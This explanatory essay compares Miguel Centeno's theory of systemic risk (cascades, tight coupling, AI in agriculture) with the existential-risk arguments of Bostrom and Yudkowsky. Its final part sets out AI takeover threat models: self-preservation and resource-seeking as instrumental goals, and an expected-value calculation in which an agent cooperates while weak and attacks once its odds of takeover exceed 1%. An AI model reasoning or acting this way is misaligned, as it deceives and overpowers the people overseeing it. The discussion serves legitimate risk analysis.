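# Miguel Centeno's Systemic-Risk View Compared with Existential-Risk Arguments about AI

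## How connected systems fail, in Miguel Centeno's account

Miguel Centeno is a sociologist at Princeton University who studies how failures spread through the connected systems that carry the world's food, money, energy and information. His earlier books are about war, capitalism and state-building, and in 2013 he founded Princeton's research community on Global Systemic Risk, according to Centeno's *Curriculum Vitae*. In his account of catastrophe, the connections cause most of the damage. By contrast, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the artificial intelligence (AI) theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that the gravest danger from AI is a superintelligent agent, one far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, whose goals conflict with human survival. Centeno has co-written one paper on AI, in 2021, and seems never to have answered either man in print, so a comparison must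 rely largely on his general theory.

*Systemic risk* is the risk that a whole system fails because of how its parts are connected, rather than because of one bad part. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Systemic risk is defined by its cause and existential risk by its outcome, so a single event can be both. An asteroid that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe but not a systemic one. The financial crisis of 2007–08 was a systemic failure that did not threaten human extinction. A breakdown of the world's food trade that no later generation could repair would be both systemic and existential.

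### The world as a set of flows

Centeno, Nag, Patterson and colleagues (2015), in *The Emergence of Global Systemic Risk*, define the global system as a set of tightly coupled interactions that keep information, capital, goods, services and people moving. Because the definition is based on flows and leaves out countries and companies, the system can fail even if every country and company in it survives, provided enough of the movement between them stops. They draw their evidence from five areas: trade, finance, infrastructure, climate change and public health.

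Centeno had already given his reading of finance and trade in *Global Systemic Risk* (2013), his proposal with Cinlar and colleagues for the research community. The proposal traces the 2007–08 crisis to the American housing bubble and misbehaviour by parts of the financial industry, but it attributes the global danger to the ties between banks and funds. These had become so entangled that hardly anyone could estimate the real risk of a transaction, and the losses reached firms that had behaved well. Vu Chau, an economics student with a fellowship in the group, drew the lesson for regulators in Princeton University's *A Risky Proposition*. He said the crisis showed that the system can fail even when every bank follows the rules, whereas the common view beforehand was that safe banks would add up to a safe system.

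Trade becomes more productive through just-in-time inventory (parts arrive as the factory needs them, so nobody pays to store them), economies of scale, outsourcing and the consolidation of suppliers, but past some point each of these also increases the danger to the whole system. Freight also has to pass through six narrow waterways: Panama, Suez, Gibraltar, the Bosporus, Hormuz and Malacca. These are easy to identify, but Centeno and colleagues see a greater threat in how purchases and supplies depend on one another, which can cause a shortage even when all six waterways are open.

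Cases like these show that local trouble can become global, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it does, since the group chose fields where interdependence was already plain. In 2013 the group had no agreed measure of systemic risk. In its proposal, it left for later research the question of whether the risk rises in step with complexity or jumps at thresholds.

### From complexity to cascade

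The group calls a system complex when the interactions among its parts produce behaviour that nobody could work out from the parts alone. An early example was trans-Atlantic air traffic, which has more than 500,000 flights a year and no central office that decides the day's network. In its slides for a colloquium in Warsaw, Princeton University's *Global Systemic Risk* (2022), the group illustrates the scale by counting combinations. A hundred agents can form $2^{100}$ different groups, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and adding one more agent to a system of $n$ agents adds $n$ possible links. Nearly all of those groups never do anything together, and the count doesn't measure how many ways the system can fail, but it supports the conclusion that no regulator can check the combinations one by one.

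Complexity becomes dangerous when combined with tight coupling, in which parts are linked with so little slack or delay that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. Stock in a warehouse loosens a link by giving people time to respond. Centeno said in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *We're in This Together* (2016) that Puerto Rico usually has only two weeks' worth of food. Importing much of its food is efficient, but if a storm shuts a port, the island has two weeks to restore supplies before food runs out.

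Systems with both properties are prone to what Charles Perrow called normal accidents. Perrow, a Yale sociologist who taught Centeno as a doctoral student, developed the idea from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several failures interacted in a way that nobody had anticipated, and he published it in a 1984 book of the same name. He called these accidents normal because they result from the system's structure, not because they are frequent. With enough hidden interactions and too little slack, even careful operators under good managers will eventually have one. Perrow advised radically redesigning or abandoning such technologies if they could also cause a catastrophe.

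Centeno extends the idea from a single plant to the world economy, where Perrow's advice is hard to follow. A power plant has an owner and a control room, but the global system grew out of millions of separate decisions. The description of Centeno's online course, *Global Systemic Risk*, refers to a world where "no one is in charge". Centeno and colleagues also grant that few people would argue for abandoning the system and returning to self-sufficient national economies, even if that were possible. They call instead for institutions that make dangerous interactions less likely and less damaging.

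Feedback occurs when an effect acts back on its cause. In finance, a model that understates risk encourages people to take more of it, which makes the model more wrong. Feedback can also steady a system, as a thermostat steadies the temperature of a room. But in *Conservation of fragility and the collapse of social orders*, the ecologists Anderies and Levin (2023) argue that the networks of regulating feedback in a complex society can grow opaque and hide weak points, and that they help create trade-offs in which robustness in one respect comes with fragility in another.

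That makes the next mechanism, the tipping point, hard to predict. A tipping point is a threshold past which a small push produces a large and sudden change. The Warsaw slides describe systems that look stable while their fragility grows, until a minor disturbance causes a catastrophe. Adam Elga, a philosopher in the Princeton group, suspected that a long run without disaster makes the public and policymakers complacent about such systems. He designed experiments on how well people account for a small but real chance of catastrophic failure.

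A cascade is a chain of failures in which each one causes the next. When a volcano erupted in Iceland in April 2010, the ash disrupted air travel across Europe for about a week. Workers on Kenyan flower farms lost their jobs because the flowers could not reach buyers, and Nissan stopped making some models in Japan because it lacked parts. After the 2011 floods in Thailand, car sales in neighbouring Malaysia fell as much as 25% below the previous year's. Both events show the route a larger failure might take, which interests the Princeton group more than the trigger does. Neither came close to bringing down the global system, and a sceptic can fairly cite both as signs of resilience, since the ash cleared and the planes flew again.

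Centeno's candidate for the larger failure was the internet. He considered it fairly robust by design. But according to Princeton University's account of the project, he worried that a catastrophic failure there could quickly spread to everything else, because power grids, banks and transport all rely on it. He added in the alumni magazine that returning to the technology of 1975 would not be a workable alternative, because people would have to dismantle ships and planes to make them work without the internet.

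### When a failure counts as a collapse

Most cascades stop somewhere. Princeton University's 2022 slides reserve the term *systemic collapse* for events that meet three conditions:

1. The event critically impairs the system's ability to perform its core function.
2. The collapse shows hysteresis: the system does not simply return to its old state once the pressure that broke it has gone.
3. The main cause lies inside the system, even if an outside shock triggered the event.

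The theory's most distinctive requirement is that the cause be internal, which is also the hardest of the three requirements to apply. The slides classify conquest, disease, bad luck and climate shifts that people did not cause as external. They classify loss of legitimacy, unsustainable inequality, splits among elites, normal accidents and the overuse of resources as internal.

Disease is on the external list, but Centeno's remarks on Ebola suggest that an epidemic can also be an internal failure. He told the alumni magazine that without globalization the virus would have disappeared once it had consumed its local hosts; cities gave it larger populations to infect, and aeroplanes let it spread further. One workable test of whether a pandemic is an external shock or an internal failure is to ask whether the same germ would have done the same damage in a world with fewer links. But nobody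 can observe that world, so two careful historians could reasonably disagree about the answer.

### Why efficiency can cost resilience

Most of these mechanisms appear together in a toy example, invented for this report and much simpler than anything in Centeno's work. Four suppliers share a load equally, and each can carry at most 100 units. If one drops out, the other three split its share.

Say each supplier carries 70, for a total of 280. One fails. The remaining three now carry 93.3 each, which is under their limit, and every customer still gets served. Now say each carries 90, for a total of 360. One fails, the other three face 120 each, and all of them go down. The initial failure was the same both times. In general, with $n$ suppliers of capacity $c$, the system survives the loss of one only if each carries no more than

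$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,c,$$

which for four suppliers of capacity 100 comes to 75.

A supplier that moves from 74 to 76 sees no sign of trouble as it passes 75. It fills its orders as before and earns slightly more from the same equipment, so an inspector who looked only at daily performance would find an improvement. The change will show only when a shock comes and the supplier needs the idle capacity that had looked like waste. In this sense, efficiency can reduce resilience, which is a system's ability to take a shock and keep working or recover.

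To carry 360 units and survive the loss of one supplier, the group needs a fifth member. Each of the five then carries 72 units, rising to 90 if one fails. This requires 25% more capacity, and customers would notice no difference on an ordinary day. A supplier that cuts its own spare capacity keeps the whole saving, while the added danger falls on everyone in the network, so there is little reason to expect a market to settle on 75 by itself.

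The toy case also has hysteresis. If the four suppliers try to reopen one at a time after the collapse, the first faces all the demand alone, so demand has to fall from 360 to 100 before it can stay open. Before the collapse, the four could have met a demand of 300 even after losing one supplier. Reopening all four at once would work, but somebody would have to coordinate it.

Real firms can ration, find substitutes or run overtime, and their loads never divide so neatly, but more realistic models give similar results. *Climate stress test of the global supply chain network* describes a simulation that combines company-level data with flood hazard maps. When inventories were lean rather than abundant, the shock spread faster, losses were higher and there were fewer recoveries.

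Centeno says that safety nets that provide slack, such as redundant equipment on power grids, are expensive and can encourage riskier behaviour. Researchers who study normal accidents add that backup devices make a system more complicated, and that workers may relax because they trust the backup. Centeno also sees problems with the alternatives to slack. Warning systems help only so far, regulations can cause unintended problems, and shut-off switches such as quarantines are hard to use, both practically and ethically.

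### Legitimacy, inequality and slow decline

Centeno's account, which up to this point is mostly what an engineer might write, becomes sociological when he turns from supply networks to whole societies in *How Worlds Collapse*, a 2023 volume he edited with Peter Callahan, Paul Larcey and Thayer Patterson. Its opening chapter, *Globalization and Fragility*, by Centeno, Callahan and colleagues, describes a complex society as a system of systems. Farming, water, energy, transport, finance and the wider economy each add a layer of complexity, which also makes the society more fragile. The editors apply this scheme to past societies, hoping to understand the weak points of the present one.

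Unlike the supplier networks, the past societies include people who may stop cooperating. In Drumm's *SPIA Researchers Co-Edit Book With Contributions From Global Scholars*, an article from Princeton's school of public affairs, Centeno lists what failed societies tend to have in common: divided elites, high inequality, doubts about legitimacy and overuse of the environment. He gives special weight to legitimacy, the factor that a purely material analysis leaves unexplained. In his view, a society that loses a great deal has a much better chance of surviving if its people do not question their basic mutual understandings.

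In a food shortage, for example, rationing would spread the loss thinly as long as people accepted it. If they suspected that the rich or the well connected were exempt, they might hoard, which would add to the load at the worst possible time. Acceptance of the rules would therefore serve the same purpose as spare capacity in the toy case. Inequality and elite division would matter for the same reason, since both reduce the willingness to share a loss and the ability to organize a response. GARP's *Societal Collapse in a Warming World*, a podcast for risk managers, similarly describes inequality as weakening trust, institutions and the capacity to respond when a shock arrives.

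Legitimacy, however, is much harder to measure than warehouse stocks. Once a government has fallen, almost anyone can find signs that people had stopped believing in it. The theory can use a loss of legitimacy to explain the fall only if that loss is visible beforehand, in evidence other than the fall itself.

Collapse of this kind is usually gradual. The scholars in Drumm's article agree that the average person living through one would probably not recognize it. Centeno describes holes opening between the parts of a society while other links remain. John Haldon, a Princeton historian who contributed a chapter on Byzantium, notes that writers cover the fall of the Roman Empire in a sentence, though it took 250 years and spanned seven or eight generations.

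That timescale does not fit easily with the grounded flights of 2010. The theory can account for both if fragility builds over generations and individual breakdowns happen fast. The supplier case follows that pattern, with a slow rise from 70 to 90 and then failure in an afternoon. But a decline of 250 years contains many breakdowns and many partial repairs, so it is hard to say when the core function was lost, or even which function was the core one. The example also shows how far a systemic collapse can fall short of an existential catastrophe, since people went on living in Italy after Rome's institutions failed. Haydn Belfield discusses the relation between collapse, recovery and existential risk in a later chapter of the same book.

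### Links that absorb shocks, and societies that survive

Connections also protect people, which is the most obvious difficulty for any theory that blames connections for failures. When floods after Hurricane Katrina shut the only American plant that made Folgers coffee, in New Orleans, its owner, Procter & Gamble, could not make or distribute the product for three weeks. Open Markets Institute's *Systemic Supply Chain Risk* reports that no coffee shortage followed. Other manufacturers filled the gap, and fear of losing customers to them drove Procter & Gamble's efforts to restart the plant. The same text concludes that, with so much capacity and so many competing products in the world, it is difficult to imagine a systemic shortage that stops an entire industry.

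The supplier example fits both the Folgers case, in which the coffee makers evidently had some slack, and the pessimists' view. Compare the four linked suppliers with four isolated ones, each serving only its own customers. At a load of 70 each, one failure leaves 70 units unserved in the isolated system and none in the linked one. At 90, one failure leaves 90 units unserved in the isolated system and all 360 in the linked one. If two of the four fail at a load of 70, the two survivors in the linked system face 140 each and it loses everything, while the isolated suppliers lose half. Links protect against shocks small enough for the system's slack to absorb, but they spread larger ones.

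This saves the theory, but if the theory can explain both the shortage that happened and the one that did not, it predicts very little until someone measures the slack in advance. Measuring it looks feasible for a single industry, but Centeno's own argument suggests that nobody can do it completely for a global system as complex as the one he describes.

Perrow's half of the theory faces a similar challenge. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that have avoided catastrophe while running complex, hazardous operations, such as air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers. If practice and discipline can hold off normal accidents for decades, a system's structure does not alone determine whether it fails. But each of those organizations has a chain of command to enforce discipline, and it is hard to see who could do the same for world trade.

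Centeno himself points to a larger gap. Some societies have the divided elites, inequality, doubtful legitimacy and overused land that are supposed to signal collapse, yet they do not collapse. He told Drumm that why they survive is "the real question we can't address", and called it the question of what makes a society resilient. This admission considerably weakens the list of warning signs, because a trait shared by failed societies is of little use as a warning if surviving societies share it too. Only a comparison with the survivors can separate the causes of collapse from the ordinary troubles of large states. *How Worlds Collapse* includes some material for that comparison, with chapters on Byzantium between 650 and 800, seven centuries of crisis and resilience among the Pueblo peoples, and Europe after the Black Death. In the title of another chapter, Anders Sandberg asks whether societies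 age or whether collapse is "just bad luck". The greater the role of luck, the more often those warning signs will appear in societies that go on to last for centuries.

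## What Centeno and his co-authors wrote about AI

Centeno's one paper on AI applies his theory to farming, forestry and fishing. In *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, Galaz, Centeno and colleagues (2021) asked which systemic risks could arise as AI spreads through industries that depend on living ecosystems. Victor Galaz, of the Beijer Institute of Ecological Economics in Stockholm, led the work, and Centeno is the second of fifteen authors. According to the article's statement of contributions, Centeno helped design the study and write the draft but did not collect or analyse the data, so the claims are the group's rather than his alone. The article and an earlier discussion paper are the main record of his views on AI. No later statement by him on the subject has turned up, nor any reply to Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

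Seth Baum, one of the co-authors, directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. His summary of the article for the institute, *Artificial Intelligence, Systemic Risks, and Sustainability*, begins with AI's growing role in a range of global catastrophic risks. The article itself is more modest. It does not discuss superintelligence or human extinction, and its example of a cascade stops at a regional food supply chain.

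### What the group counted

Centeno and his co-authors use "AI" to mean technology based on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. They also include associated products such as farm sensors and robots. They found 1,114 companies in the investor database Crunchbase that were developing such products for agriculture, forestry or aquaculture, with agriculture the most prominent. According to Baum's summary, total investment was $8.5 billion between 2007 and 2020. The United States had the most companies, but China had almost 3.5 times as much investment.

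The discussion paper *Machine intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (2021) used a smaller sample of 339 companies, 275 of them in agriculture. It had funding data for only 177 of the 339, and those data end in 2019, so the $8.5 billion does not describe that sample. Galaz, Centeno and colleagues also sent the 339 companies a survey about privacy, security and transparency, which 23 completed. They then checked what the companies had published. Only 46, or 14%, had any public policy on data, and 44 of those only explained how they handled their users' personal data.

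These counts show where companies and money have gone. Applying Centeno's theory requires knowing how many farms use the products, how many of those farms depend on the same supplier, and how often the systems fail, none of which the counts show.

### From five risks to four

The published article lists four risks: algorithmic bias, unequal access, cascading failures, and trade-offs between efficiency and resilience. Bias can arise when a model trained on data from a large industrial farm gives advice to a smallholder. The discussion paper mentions forest-monitoring and carbon models that were developed in Australia and caused controversy in Indonesia. A model can also go wrong because the climate has changed since its data were collected. Even a sound model can mislead its users. For example, many farmers have used precision equipment to apply more nitrogen fertilizer, when the aim was to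 apply less.

When one farm gets bad advice, a single part of the system fails. The risk becomes systemic when thousands of farms buy the same off-the-shelf software and make the same mistake in the same season. There is reason to expect this, because Baum's summary describes environmental analysis becoming concentrated in a few AI-driven corporations. Unequal access is mainly a problem of fairness. Large farms seem to gain the most because they can spread the fixed cost over more land, while small farmers struggle to get the data at all.

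The discussion paper included a fifth risk, misinformation. It described automated accounts that attacked the climate activist Greta Thunberg and spread conspiracy theories during Australia's 2019 bushfires. Galaz and colleagues advised readers to treat this evidence with care, and the final article omits the topic without giving a reason. Of the five risks, misinformation was the closest to Centeno's sociology. The discussion paper warned that polarization and mistrust of science could undermine the response to a crisis, and a loss of legitimacy has a similar effect in Centeno's account of collapsing societies.

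### A cascade that starts on well-run farms

Galaz and colleagues name the links in a farm cascade but do not follow one case from beginning to end. Put in order, and with some details filled in for illustration, the links run like this:

1. Sensors on a farm record conditions in the fields. Farms rarely have the computing power to analyse the readings, so the data go to a cloud service.
2. The service's model turns the readings into instructions, such as when to water, and semi-automated equipment carries them out, typically in real time.
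3. Many farms in the region use the same service. Each maintains its equipment and follows its instructions properly.
4. The service fails, because of a software fault or because an attacker has got in. All the farms lose their instructions at once, or receive wrong ones.
5. Harvests fall across the region. The mills and shops that buy from one farm cannot turn to its neighbour, which has the same trouble, and the shortage moves down the supply chain.

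A cascade that begins with a fault inside the system is what Perrow called a normal accident. An outside attacker exploits the same shared dependence.

Whether step 4 leads to step 5 depends on how much slack there is. A farmer who can still open the valves by hand may lose very little, and a region with stocks or imports can cover a poor harvest. A one-day outage would matter far more in a heatwave than in a wet spring. The article doesn't estimate how long a region could cope, so it shows that a shortage could happen this way but not how likely it is.

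Its real example is a series of ransomware attacks that shut many American meat plants in June 2021. The Beijer Institute's *AI in farming can create new sustainability risks* (2021) presents the shutdowns as this risk coming true. The shutdowns show that a digital attack can stop food production at many sites. But ransomware locks a victim's computers until someone pays, and neither text attributes the shutdowns to an AI system or describes a resulting food shortage.

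The AI does not need goals of its own at any point in the sequence, which distinguishes the farm case from the danger that worries Bostrom and Yudkowsky. One objection is that an ordinary irrigation timer run from the cloud could fail in the same way. Centeno and his co-authors would presumably reply that AI adds more connections to systems that were already complex, and lets machines act on each other's outputs with less human involvement. This is plausible, though it makes AI a further step in automation and not a new kind of hazard. They concede that they cannot yet tell whether the risks are intrinsic to AI or come from people putting new technology to new uses faster than the rules can adapt.

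AI might also make the system safer. The article discusses decentralized systems that adapt to local changes and share information, which could help people respond to problems on farms and in forests. If a network warned one farm about a pest on the next, its links would help absorb the shock.

### How optimising for yield can wear down resilience

The cascade needs something to break. The trade-off between efficiency and resilience can do harm while everything works as designed.

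Galaz and colleagues worry about software that raises the output of one crop while the surrounding land loses functions that nobody is measuring, not about efficiency itself. Pollinators, predators of pests, and decomposers help sustain production, and variety among crops and wild species helps a landscape survive a drought or a new pest. As that variety declines, the ecosystem becomes more likely to undergo a regime shift, an abrupt and sometimes irreversible change.

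An invented example shows how good advice to each farm can be bad for a region. A hundred farms can each grow one of two crops. The first yields 10 tonnes per farm in a normal year and 2 in a drought, and the second yields 8 and 6. Drought comes one year in ten, so the average yields are

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 2 = 9.2 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 6 = 7.8.$$

Software that maximises average yield recommends the first crop to everyone, which is the right choice by that measure. In a drought the region then harvests 200 tonnes, but it would harvest 400 if half the farms had grown the second crop. The mixture lowers average output by about 8%, from 920 tonnes a year to 850. If the region needs 300 tonnes to avoid hunger, only the mixture produces enough in a drought.

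People gave the software in this example a target that left out the worst year, and it optimized for that target correctly, with no hidden aim. If they asked for the highest yield in a drought, it would recommend the second crop, so AI could equally well help farmers build resilience. The obstacle is the same as with the suppliers' spare capacity. A farm that plants the second crop harvests 1.4 tonnes less in an average year, while the whole region shares the protection.

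The authors describe a similar pressure on real farms. Automation pays best on large holdings, which gives owners a reason to merge and simplify their land, despite evidence that smaller farms tend to be more productive and biodiverse over longer periods. Knowledge that local farmers have built up over generations may also disappear, since much of it was never recorded as data. However, industrial farming was simplifying landscapes long before AI, and the authors accept that it will be hard to measure how much AI adds, which they leave as a question for research.

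### Safe products in an unsafe network

When Centeno and his co-authors wrote, voluntary principles were the main way of governing AI. They searched 186 documents on ethical or responsible AI and counted keywords. Terms such as transparency, accountability and bias appeared much more often than terms about climate, biodiversity, farming or the oceans. They call this a rough and imperfect measure, and it can't distinguish a binding commitment from a passing mention. Still, it suggests that few people drafting the principles had ecosystems in mind.

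Technical standards focused too narrowly on known problems, such as a lack of transparency, and on the procedures of individual organizations. Proposed regulations dealt mostly with harm to individuals, such as injuries to consumers from unsafe products. The European Union's draft AI Act mentioned environmental sustainability as an optional extra.

All of these could work as intended and still miss the farm cascade. The sensors, the cloud service and the tractors might each meet their own standard, but no inspector would have asked how many farms relied on the same service. Bank regulators made much the same mistake before 2008, when they focused on individual banks and paid too little attention to the connections between them.

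Galaz and colleagues instead ask for adaptive, polycentric governance. Adaptive rules would change as the climate, ecosystems and technology change. In polycentric governance, many public and private bodies act together, using both compulsory rules and self-regulation. Galaz and colleagues also want the standards for farm machinery and electronics to cover systemic risk. Their proposal would not stop AI development, unlike later calls to halt work on superintelligence.

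Governance of this kind suits a system that nobody controls, but the proposal leaves out the details it most needs: who would map the shared dependence on a supplier, who would pay for spare capacity, and who would decide when the various bodies disagreed. The authors observe that neither governments nor international institutions have stopped the erosion of ecosystems. They offer this as a reason not to rely on environmental law to make up for weak governance of AI, but it is also a reason to doubt that the same institutions would do better in a looser network.

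The authors describe many of the risks as tentative and hard to quantify. Their evidence also predates today's AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. In the 2021 article, AI mostly makes predictions, gives advice or steers a machine. An agent that ordered a farm's supplies and negotiated with other companies' agents would create links that the article's data do not cover, and could start a cascade as well as transmit one.

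### What "systemic risk" came to mean

In their expert assessment *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Schön, Hoffmann and Becker cite the group's 2021 article among studies that looked beyond AI's direct use of energy and water. The assessment covers harms that arise when AI becomes part of social, economic and physical infrastructure and that spread through feedback.

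Schön and colleagues trace the risks further back than the farm network, to the concentrated power, weak governance, market pressure and technical opacity that shape how companies build and use AI. These conditions encourage processes such as the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it. The eventual harms include the loss of local knowledge and weaker ecosystems. Schön and colleagues want compulsory assessments of systemic risk before any large-scale deployment, and independent checks in place of companies' own reports. Both recommendations are more definite than anything in the 2021 proposal, but the evidence has advanced less. They reviewed the literature and interviewed six experts, two for each of three case studies, including one on agriculture, and they present the interviews as illustrations. Nobody in this line of work has yet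 measured how often an AI failure spreads from one farm to a region.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, legally defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models that can spread widely through the businesses and products that use them. Centeno's definition also includes spread, but he looks for the danger in the connections between parts, whereas the Act locates it in a model's capabilities. *Systemic AI risks from catalyst to cataclysm* (2025), a talk that compares the legal term with the sociology of risk, offers the hypothesis that the uncertainty now comes from the raw capabilities of AI systems and no longer just from human ignorance or an unpredictable environment. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) consider the concept undertheorized and draw on finance, complex systems and cybersecurity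 for a firmer one.

The legal sense also covers the concern of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. A 2024 taxonomy of systemic risks from general-purpose AI, by Risto Uuk and colleagues, builds on the Act's definition and includes both loss of control over AI and environmental harm. Two people who say they work on systemic risk from AI may therefore be studying quite different dangers. The difference matters in practice because a modest program that only advised farmers on crops would fall outside the Act's category of systemic risk, even if half the farms in a region depended on it.

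## The argument from superintelligent agents in Bostrom and Yudkowsky

The AI in the farm cascade has no aims of its own. Bostrom and Yudkowsky worry about AI that does, so their argument is agent-centred: it locates the danger in a system that pursues its own goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, set out the philosophical part, which he expanded in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), added claims about how companies now build AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The combined argument has five premises:

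1. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.
2. A wide range of final goals would give a capable agent reasons to keep itself running, protect its goals from change and acquire resources.
3. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead over all rivals large enough to impose its aims on the world.
4. Developers grow AI systems by training and cannot specify their goals, so a superintelligence would almost certainly have goals that nobody intended.
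5. The first failure with a superintelligence may leave nobody able to try again.

Bostrom makes the first three claims in his paper and concludes that such an agent could be extremely dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds one with anything like present methods, everyone will die. The two conclusions differ mostly because of the claims about training and second tries.

### Why a clever machine need not be a kind one

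The first premise, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which an agent could use to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach. If the thesis is right, a machine could be clever enough to threaten humanity without being wise enough to refrain.

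Bostrom's orthogonality thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but it does not depend on that view. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to understand them fully.

The orthogonality thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It doesn't show that a dangerous goal is likely, and Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that giving a machine a chosen goal is easy. Someone who rejects the thesis can hope that intelligence will bring good values with it, but accepting the thesis isn't by itself a reason to expect trouble.

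### Why a harmless goal can lead to harm

A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and gets more computers. Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals have reasons to seek many of the same things as means to those goals. His list of these things also includes greater intelligence and better technology. Even if the machine has no hostility toward people, they could get in its way because they might switch it off, and because they use and consist of matter and energy that it could use. The argument needs this premise because, without it, a machine with a bizarre goal might pursue that goal and leave everyone alone.

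Giving an agent a modest goal may not limit what it does. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check that it had made 32, as long as checking didn't interfere with anything else it cared about. Bostrom allows for exceptions, since an agent might change its own goals to win the trust of others, and one without easy ways to gather resources might not expand. He also concedes that rivals of similar power would complicate this analysis in ways nobody yet fully understands.

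An invented calculation shows how much depends on the agent's chance of winning. Suppose that cooperating with people gives an agent 1 unit of whatever it wants, a successful takeover gives it 100, and a failed takeover gives it nothing because people shut it down. If $p$ is the chance of success, an agent that maximises its expected total will attempt a takeover when

$$100p > 1, \quad\text{that is, when } p > 0.01.$$

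The agent cooperates until its chance of a successful takeover exceeds 1%, then attacks, though its goal has not changed. This is why Bostrom warns that good conduct based on such calculations could "instantly take a sinister turn" when circumstances change. Years of good behaviour from a weak system would be poor evidence of how a strong one would behave. The threshold also depends on how much the agent values a takeover. If a takeover were worth only 1.01 units, the agent would need a 99% chance of success before it was worth trying.

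### Decisive advantage, and the place of infrastructure

The third premise explains how a dangerous agent could become a danger to everyone. If an agent had many equals, the others might contain it. Bostrom therefore concentrates on the first superintelligence, which might get so far ahead that no person, state or machine could oppose it. His claim applies only if the agent is in a position to become the first and has goals open-ended enough for that lead to matter.

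Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident. According to the account of their book on Kris Yotam's wiki, they compare humanity to a person playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. Anyone can predict that the person will lose, even though predicting the program's moves would require playing as well as it does.

Even with such a lead, an agent would need electricity, data networks, laboratories and factories, but the danger comes from the conflict between its goals and human survival. Ample slack in every power grid and payment system might lower the agent's chance of success, but it would not change its motive. In the calculation above, a lower chance could keep an agent just over the 1% line from attacking, while an agent whose chance fell from 90% to 80% would still attack.

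### Grown by training, with no second try

Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting the numbers inside a network until its outputs score well, rather than by writing a goal into it. Many different internal drives could produce the same good scores but lead to very different behaviour in situations that the training never covered. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it "vanishingly unlikely" that the goals of a superintelligence made this way would match human values. If they are wrong, and training reliably produces the intended goals, the earlier premises describe a hazard that developers know how to avoid.

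Yudkowsky and Soares's remaining premise is that a superintelligence that escaped control would not let people correct their mistake. Safety methods would therefore have to work the first time, on a system more capable than any people had tested them on. Aircraft designers, by contrast, could learn from crashes because each crash left other designers alive to study it. If early AI failures turned out to be small and easy to notice, trial and error could work for AI too.

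Lawfare's review of the book calls its central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals (alignment), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. The last question may matter most for policy. Governments could learn a lot from a decade of alarming but survivable accidents, but only if the weaker systems failed in the same ways as the strong ones.

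### The case for a halt

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents the book's view that, by default, whoever builds superhuman AI will lose control of it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore conclude that nations should enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. Their proposed treaty has no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay.

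The proposal is severe because it assumes that a single failure anywhere could kill everyone, in which case a rule that makes most laboratories careful is not enough. MIRI's *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* accepts that some countries might refuse to sign and recklessly proceed, so it calls for monitoring and strict enforcement, with the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents. The treaty can control infrastructure because large data centres are relatively easy to find, but the ban on algorithm research would be much harder to police.

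The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* reports that Yudkowsky told the New York Times he would count the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty to shut AI down. He said anything less would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

### Bostrom's catastrophes without an AI agent

Bostrom's work on existential risk covers more than rogue machines, though people often treat them as its only subject. His classification of existential catastrophes includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops much further. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he considers how technology could devastate civilization through ordinary human behaviour. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys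 the civilization that invents it.

By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in global economic output that lasts over a decade. This is a lower bar than existential catastrophe. He describes four ways to reach it:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery |
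| 2a | Powerful actors gain strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear war that favours whoever strikes first |
| 2b | A great many people gain from actions that each do slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that nobody intended | A physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter |

None of these types requires an AI with goals. Type 2b comes closest to Centeno's concerns, because nobody involved has to be malicious, careless or even important. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction of their income, but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He suspects that saving less than 1% of annual income might tempt enough people. The farmers who all planted the higher-yielding crop faced a similar incentive.

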